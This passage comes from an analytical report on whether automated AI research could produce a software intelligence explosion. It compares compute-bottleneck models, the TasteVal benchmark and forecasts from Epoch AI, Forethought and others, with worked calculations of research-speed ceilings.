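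Real research rarely comes with a quick and reliable score either. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts could also see their scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions.

TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve, so it measures only one of two kinds of research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing "what mountain to climb", from tactical taste, which is choosing how to climb it. TasteVal measures the tactical kind. The closest evidence on strategic taste comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with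 experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss. Safety proposals may be harder to judge than ideas for more efficient training, and the researchers' preferences might be wrong.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, nor did any of the experts' submissions. The test therefore measures how well models choose and adapt known methods, but provides no evidence on the "way better ideas" that Davidson also hoped for.

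Some of the limitations make the models look worse than they are. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and a company could spend far more on the model's thinking. The models also had room to improve. The best experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this. It also rarely stopped an experiment early.

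Judgement may itself depend on experiments. *Research is exploration*, a post on LessWrong, argues that researchers acquire taste from experience with experiments, and that this taste goes out of date as the field advances. If so, q can't keep rising without a steady supply of new results. A million AI workers could share what they learned from each experiment, but they would still have to run the experiments.

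Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that, if progress on their tasks carried over to leading companies, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index would make experimental compute about 15% more productive. That almost equals the 15.4% rise in research effort per point that Cunningham and colleagues consider necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. Better judgement would therefore bring the loop close to the threshold even if extra AI workers added nothing. When Jaffe and Sherburn included the benefit of more capable workers, the loop passed the threshold for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

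The result assumes that AI systems direct all the research. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Companies' accounts suggest that compute's share is around 70%.

### Faster progress while compute is growing

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

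OpenAI's compute was growing throughout, so this may not be a case of AI researchers overcoming a shortage of compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a backlog of computing power at the same time. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

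Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic and explained that pretraining loss leaves out the later reinforcement learning stage. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of ability don't show the break in trend found in OpenAI's loss data.

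Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic may still have needed a lot of compute to find those algorithms, because a company can keep its final training runs small while using more and more chips for experiments. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

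Growing compute hides the effect of the elasticity. The table shows research speed at the end of a year in which cognitive labour rises tenfold, assuming a compute weight of one half. It compares fixed chips with research compute growing at the rate Ho and Whitfill assumed.

| Research compute | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Grows 3.7-fold | 5.8 | 6.1 |

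With growing compute, the two predictions differ by only about 5%, far less than the error in any measure of AI progress.

Evidence from Anthropic has the same weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) summarises the finding as a rough doubling in the speed of progress, which METR guessed was mostly due to AI, while training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson considered this evidence against the most extreme view, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. The finding doesn't test the view he found more plausible, in which compute limits research to several times today's speed.

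The CES function supports his caution. With fixed chips and a compute weight of one half, doubling the speed of research takes 5.2 times as much labour at ρ = −0.4 and 4 times as much at ρ = 0. Nobody can measure the contribution of AI workers precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

AI may not have caused the speed-up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still poor. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

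### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Some experiments can't start until others have finished, however many chips and workers a company has. Ho and Whitfill remarked that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a researcher known for OpenAI's early GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. The growth equation used so far allows this. Its parallel-work penalty, λ, reduces the benefit of extra effort but never caps it. With λ at 0.5, a million times the effort still makes research a thousand times faster.

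The economist Phil Trammell proposed a model that does have a cap, which Ho and Whitfill describe in their appendix. It combines research effort, R, with the current quality of software, A, in a CES function. The simplest equation of this kind is

dA/dt = θ · [b · A^ρ + (1 − b) · R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where b is the weight on existing software. Here ρ describes how well extra effort can make up for less advanced software, not how well labour can replace compute. If it is negative, then even with unlimited effort software can't improve faster than θ · b^(1/ρ) · A. Its percentage growth rate therefore has a maximum. Software could still improve exponentially, perhaps very fast, but it couldn't become infinitely good on a definite date. Ho and Whitfill noted that this model is harder to estimate than the usual one.

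In his exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson considered a cruder version in which progress eventually rises only with the logarithm of research effort. He doubted it because it implies that other sciences should have reached a point where more research was useless, and none has. But he accepted that waiting for experiments would slow research somewhat. He also pointed out that Greenblatt's historical argument doesn't address this limit, since the argument concerns the total amount of compute, not the order in which researchers have to use it.

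Faster thinking and better judgement both help when compute is limited. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each taking a week of thinking and a week of computation.

| Change, added to those above it | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Researchers think ten times faster | 20 | 1.1 | 22 |
| Better judgement halves the number of rounds | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
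| Each experiment uses twice as many chips | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |

Faster thinking alone can at most halve the total. The last change needs no new chips if the company runs half as many projects at once, and the later projects can learn from the earlier ones. But companies can't divide a training run among ever more chips without losing efficiency, so this approach has a limit too.

TasteVal measures this kind of saving, because its researchers have one chip and run one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the same result in less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that this isn't the same as needing fewer chips, because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

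### Trials with assigned compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves AI software. Random assignment is needed because companies normally give more chips to the projects they consider most promising, which would probably do better anyway. They also suggested testing whether methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, but acknowledged that few organisations could afford tests at the frontier.

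As with adding workers, measuring the elasticity would require large changes in the compute budget. With a compute weight of one half, a team given a hundredth of its usual compute would progress 10 times slower if ρ is 0 and about 26 times slower if ρ is −0.4. The cut raises the ratio of labour to compute as much as a hundredfold increase in workers would, without the cost of the extra workers. The teams would need time to adapt, and they would have to avoid copying discoveries from colleagues with more chips.

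No company appears to have published such a trial by early December 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still listed how easily labour and experimental compute can substitute for each other among the quantities that needed better data.

TasteVal is the closest published experiment, but it gives every researcher the same compute budget. Jaffe and Sherburn could turn it into a small version of the trial by running one model with, say, 10, 40 and 160 hours of computation at each of several levels of thinking. Comparing two combinations of compute and thinking that reach the same score would show how much compute the extra thinking replaced. A third combination with the same score would show how quickly this rate of substitution falls as thinking increases, which the elasticity measures.

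## What each side forecasts and what it grants

Nobody has measured how well thinking can replace experiments in AI research, so the participants' forecasts rest on judgement. Erdil and Barnett called a software intelligence explosion unlikely. Davidson put its probability at 10–40%, so he too thought it less likely than not. He wrote that it was "hard to know if I actually disagree with Epoch on the bottom line". The forecasts are hard to compare partly because the two sides had different events in mind.

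### Different events under one name

Erdil and Barnett's post for Epoch AI gives no threshold for a software intelligence explosion. Davidson's Forethought note sets a demanding one, requiring effective training compute (the compute in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software) to rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

Three weeks later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave his own forecast of a different event. He put about a 10% chance on algorithmic progress becoming ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Greenblatt has put a roughly 50% chance, with no deadline, on the loop being able to carry software more than 500-fold above trend, or about five years of ordinary software progress.

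In August 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden published a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They measured gains in years of AI progress at recent rates. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year from more chips and better software combined, so three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain.

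| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett for Epoch AI | A "software-only singularity", with no threshold | "unlikely" |
| Davidson for Forethought | 100,000-fold gain in under a year | 10–40% |
| Erdil | Tenfold faster progress for a few months, within a decade | about 10% |
| Greenblatt | More than 500-fold gain above trend | about 50% |
| Davidson and Houlden for Forethought | 1,000-fold gain within a year | about 60% |
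| The same | Ten-billion-fold gain within a year | about 20% |

Davidson's April threshold equals five years of progress on the August scale. A straight line between the two August results (57% and 18% before rounding) gives about 46% for five years, slightly above his April range. The August simulation fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, so it has no ceiling on research speed, whereas his April estimate was for an explosion "despite compute bottlenecks".

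Erdil's 10% estimate depends heavily on timing. He gave only about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, and he didn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate. If the speed-up can't happen before research is automated, his estimate implies that it has about a one-in-three chance of happening if automation arrives in time. That chance would be lower if he expected research to be automated somewhat earlier than other work. One in three is still within Davidson's range, though Davidson set no deadline for automation.

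### How high a ceiling each event needs

The ceiling on research speed offers a way to compare these events. The following calculation is new. Suppose software efficiency triples in a normal year, and a company gets unlimited AI labour on the first day, so that research runs at its ceiling C from then on. Because ideas get harder to find, software improves in the first year by a factor of

(1 + C · ln 3 / r)^r

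This is the most favourable case for a fixed ceiling, since less labour or a penalty for working in parallel would reduce the gain. The table gives the lowest ceiling that allows each event, for Epoch AI's median r in image recognition and for the top of the range that Eth and Davidson considered. (The first row uses a simpler condition: after three months at ten times normal speed, the ceiling must still allow that speed.)

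| Event | Lowest ceiling if r = 1.4 | Lowest ceiling if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times normal speed for three months | 71 | 20 |
| 1,000-fold gain in a year | 176 | 17 |
| 100,000-fold gain in a year | 4,700 | 61 |
| Ten-billion-fold gain in a year | 18 million | 1,150 |

With a compute weight of one half, the ceiling is 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, too low for any event in the table. At ρ = −0.2 it is 32, which is enough for the first two events if r is close to 4, but not for Davidson's. His event requires ρ above about −0.17 if r is 4, and above −0.08 if r is 1.4. So part of the range he considered most likely for ρ, −0.2 to 0, rules out the explosion he was forecasting. His 10–40% estimate therefore depends on ρ being close to zero, or on effects that raise the ceiling, such as better research judgement. If software normally improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required ceilings in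 the last three rows fall by about half.

### Where the 60% comes from

Davidson and Houlden assumed that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. Nobody pauses the work to check it for safety, and research compute stays constant. They drew three main inputs at random from wide ranges:

- The initial speed-up in software progress was between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
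- The returns to software research, after an allowance for fixed compute, were between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

The first input relies largely on researchers' guesses. Five researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall, and their answers averaged a factor of 5. Davidson and Houlden doubled this to 10 for software, assuming that software accounts for half of AI progress. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average was 14, or 28 for software. Such a large gap between the two methods suggests that none of the five had a firm basis for an answer.

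The median forecast of 8 is modest for the first jump in speed. With 900 times the labour and a compute weight of one half, the CES function gives a speed of 4.8 at ρ = −0.4, 10 at −0.2 and 30 at zero. A speed of 8 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.25, or to no ceiling and a fairly strong penalty for working in parallel. But the forecast is optimistic about later progress, because with an elasticity of 1 labour keeps the same influence on research however abundant it becomes.

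Forethought says the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Its broader conclusion is that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times faster than before, might be more than ten times faster, and wouldn't be thirty times faster without a major change of paradigm. Davidson and Houlden still expected the explosion to last for at least several orders of magnitude, and explicitly contrasted this with Erdil and Barnett's expectation of less than one.

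### What each side concedes

Both sides largely agree about what would happen if experiments didn't matter. Erdil and Barnett wrote for Epoch AI that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software-only singularity "might be about as likely as not". Davidson was more confident that returns would be high enough for one if compute imposed no hard limit, but he thought such a limit was plausible.

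Erdil and Barnett also conceded that "the low quality of all this evidence" left room for an elasticity of 1 or more. In late April, Erdil gave three reasons for doubting an explosion:

- A researcher's job involves much more than writing code and interpreting results, so it will be hard to automate.
- Software research needs experimental compute and data as well as thought.
- Most important innovations seem to need compute to discover, and also seem to work only at large scale.

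He called these arguments "not very strong" and said that an explosion was about as likely as not if they failed. Since his overall figure was 10%, he must have put the chance of their all failing at about 20%. That is high confidence in arguments he considered weak, although there are three and any one might be enough. In his third argument, he anticipated the research on scale-dependent algorithms by several months.

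Davidson conceded that ρ = 0, the value he and Eth had assumed in March, was "likely a bit too high". He expected compute bottlenecks to have little effect early in an explosion, but thought they "could well" block it after a few orders of magnitude, and found it entirely possible that they would do so much sooner. These concessions are substantial because an explosion of five orders of magnitude has to continue well past the point where he thought compute could block it.

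The two sides disagree about whether very fast progress could begin inside a few data centres, before AI has transformed the rest of the economy. Neither claims that a fixed supply of chips is the most likely future. Erdil considered a broader economic explosion quite plausible, with AI automating most work and economic growth funding more chips and data. Davidson and Houlden called their assumption of constant compute conservative.

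### The first hundredfold rise in labour

The two sides disagree much less about the early stages than their headline forecasts suggest. This table shows what happens when a company has a hundred times today's cognitive labour and no added compute. The last two columns give the returns to software research, r, that would keep progress accelerating beyond that point.

| ρ | Speed, compute weight 1/2 | Speed, compute weight 2/3 | r needed, compute weight 1/2 | r needed, compute weight 2/3 |
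|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 4.6 | 2 | 3 |

Moving from Epoch AI's ρ to the bottom of Davidson's preferred range raises research speed by only about 50%. The compute weight matters just as much, though the two sides barely argued about it. With any of these values, research would be two to ten times faster, a dramatic change for an AI company.

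At ρ = −0.2 and a compute weight of one half, progress would then keep accelerating only if r were above 3.5, which is close to the top of Eth and Davidson's unadjusted range. Davidson's claim that compute wouldn't block the early stages is reasonable if it means only that research would speed up a lot. If it means that each round of improvement would come faster than the last, it requires either high returns or a ρ very close to zero.

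The two sides also disagree somewhat about how soon research labour could rise a hundredfold. Erdil expected the first AI systems able to do all remote work to be no better than the human brain at turning computation into useful work, and perhaps worse. But his own figures still allow for a large AI workforce. He put the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second and all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 at about 4 × 10^21, or the equivalent of four million brains. A company with 4,000 researchers would have needed a tenth of those chips to multiply its labour a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has since grown about 3.3-fold a year, so the same workforce would now need a much smaller share of the total.

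Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research progress depends on the number of researchers and also on the ability to divide work among them, coordinate it and combine the results. In the past this ability mostly kept up with the supply of researchers, but it might not if that supply grows a hundredfold in months, even with plentiful chips.

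### Newer statements from both organisations

By 2026 both organisations were paying more attention to scale-dependent algorithms, which help more as training runs get larger. In February, Epoch AI described earlier analyses as finding an explosion "plausible but uncertain". It noted in its post on software progress that some of them had underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. But the analyses had also ignored scale-dependent innovations, which create their own compute bottleneck.

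In September, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) went further, suggesting that software might progress only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r. The post says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion" and classes the problem as a compute bottleneck rather than a data one.

In their August 2025 forecast, Davidson and Houlden drew r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal percentage changes, so it exceeded 1 in about 58% of cases. Halving r, which makes the range 0.2 to 1.8, would lower that share to about 27%. When r is below 1, progress could still become several times faster than before, but it would then slow down.

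The same Forethought post roughly estimates how much faster AI would improve once a company's AI systems could make as much research progress alone as its human researchers could alone. If the AI systems and researchers together supply ten times the previous cognitive labour, and labour accounts for about half of research progress, software would improve roughly three times faster and AI overall about twice as fast. With ρ = −0.4, the CES function implies that software would improve 2.4 times faster, so a sceptic has little reason to object to the post's estimate.

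### Two calibrations from 2026

In autumn 2026, researchers used two economic models to try to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's contribution is enough to speed up progress without more people or chips. Their calibration is about the second, a weaker condition than most of the forecasts above because it requires no particular speed or total gain.

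The calculation combines three numbers. The first is the return to research effort, set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of software on ability. Multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by 6.5 points, so each extra point requires software that is about 15% more efficient (on a logarithmic scale). With returns of 1, this takes about 15% more research effort. The third number is how much each extra point adds to research effort. If it adds less than 15%, the added effort is too small to produce the next point.

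Cunningham and colleagues estimated the third number from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The true figure for that period was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to the tasks people do, not to research as a whole. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, a fourfold gain in labour adds about 3% a point. However, the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software improves tenfold a year, which would raise the return to research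 to 2.1 and lower the threshold from their 9% to about 7%. They also expect each point's contribution to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current value.

In Karthik Tadepalli's model, published in October as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an intelligence explosion requires two kinds of progress to be fast enough. AI systems have to become able to do more research tasks, and they have to get more done per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do. He measured the first by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and found a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The second had a return of only 1.07, because efficiency had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4.

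Tadepalli then drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this share is "not the probability of an SIE" (a software intelligence explosion), since it depends on the ranges he chose. The share rises from 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

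Tadepalli acknowledges that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model". His return of 1.07 comes from crediting researchers with all the progress made while companies were also buying far more chips for experiments. If the model includes research compute that grows 3.7-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, with a compute weight of one half and an elasticity of 1, the return to extra labour on fixed chips drops to about 0.43, and only about 2.5% of the draws pass the efficiency test. With a compute weight of two thirds, almost none do. The 49% is therefore the estimated chance that AI labour could sustain the loop if experiments were never scarce, which Erdil and Barnett had already called about as likely as not.
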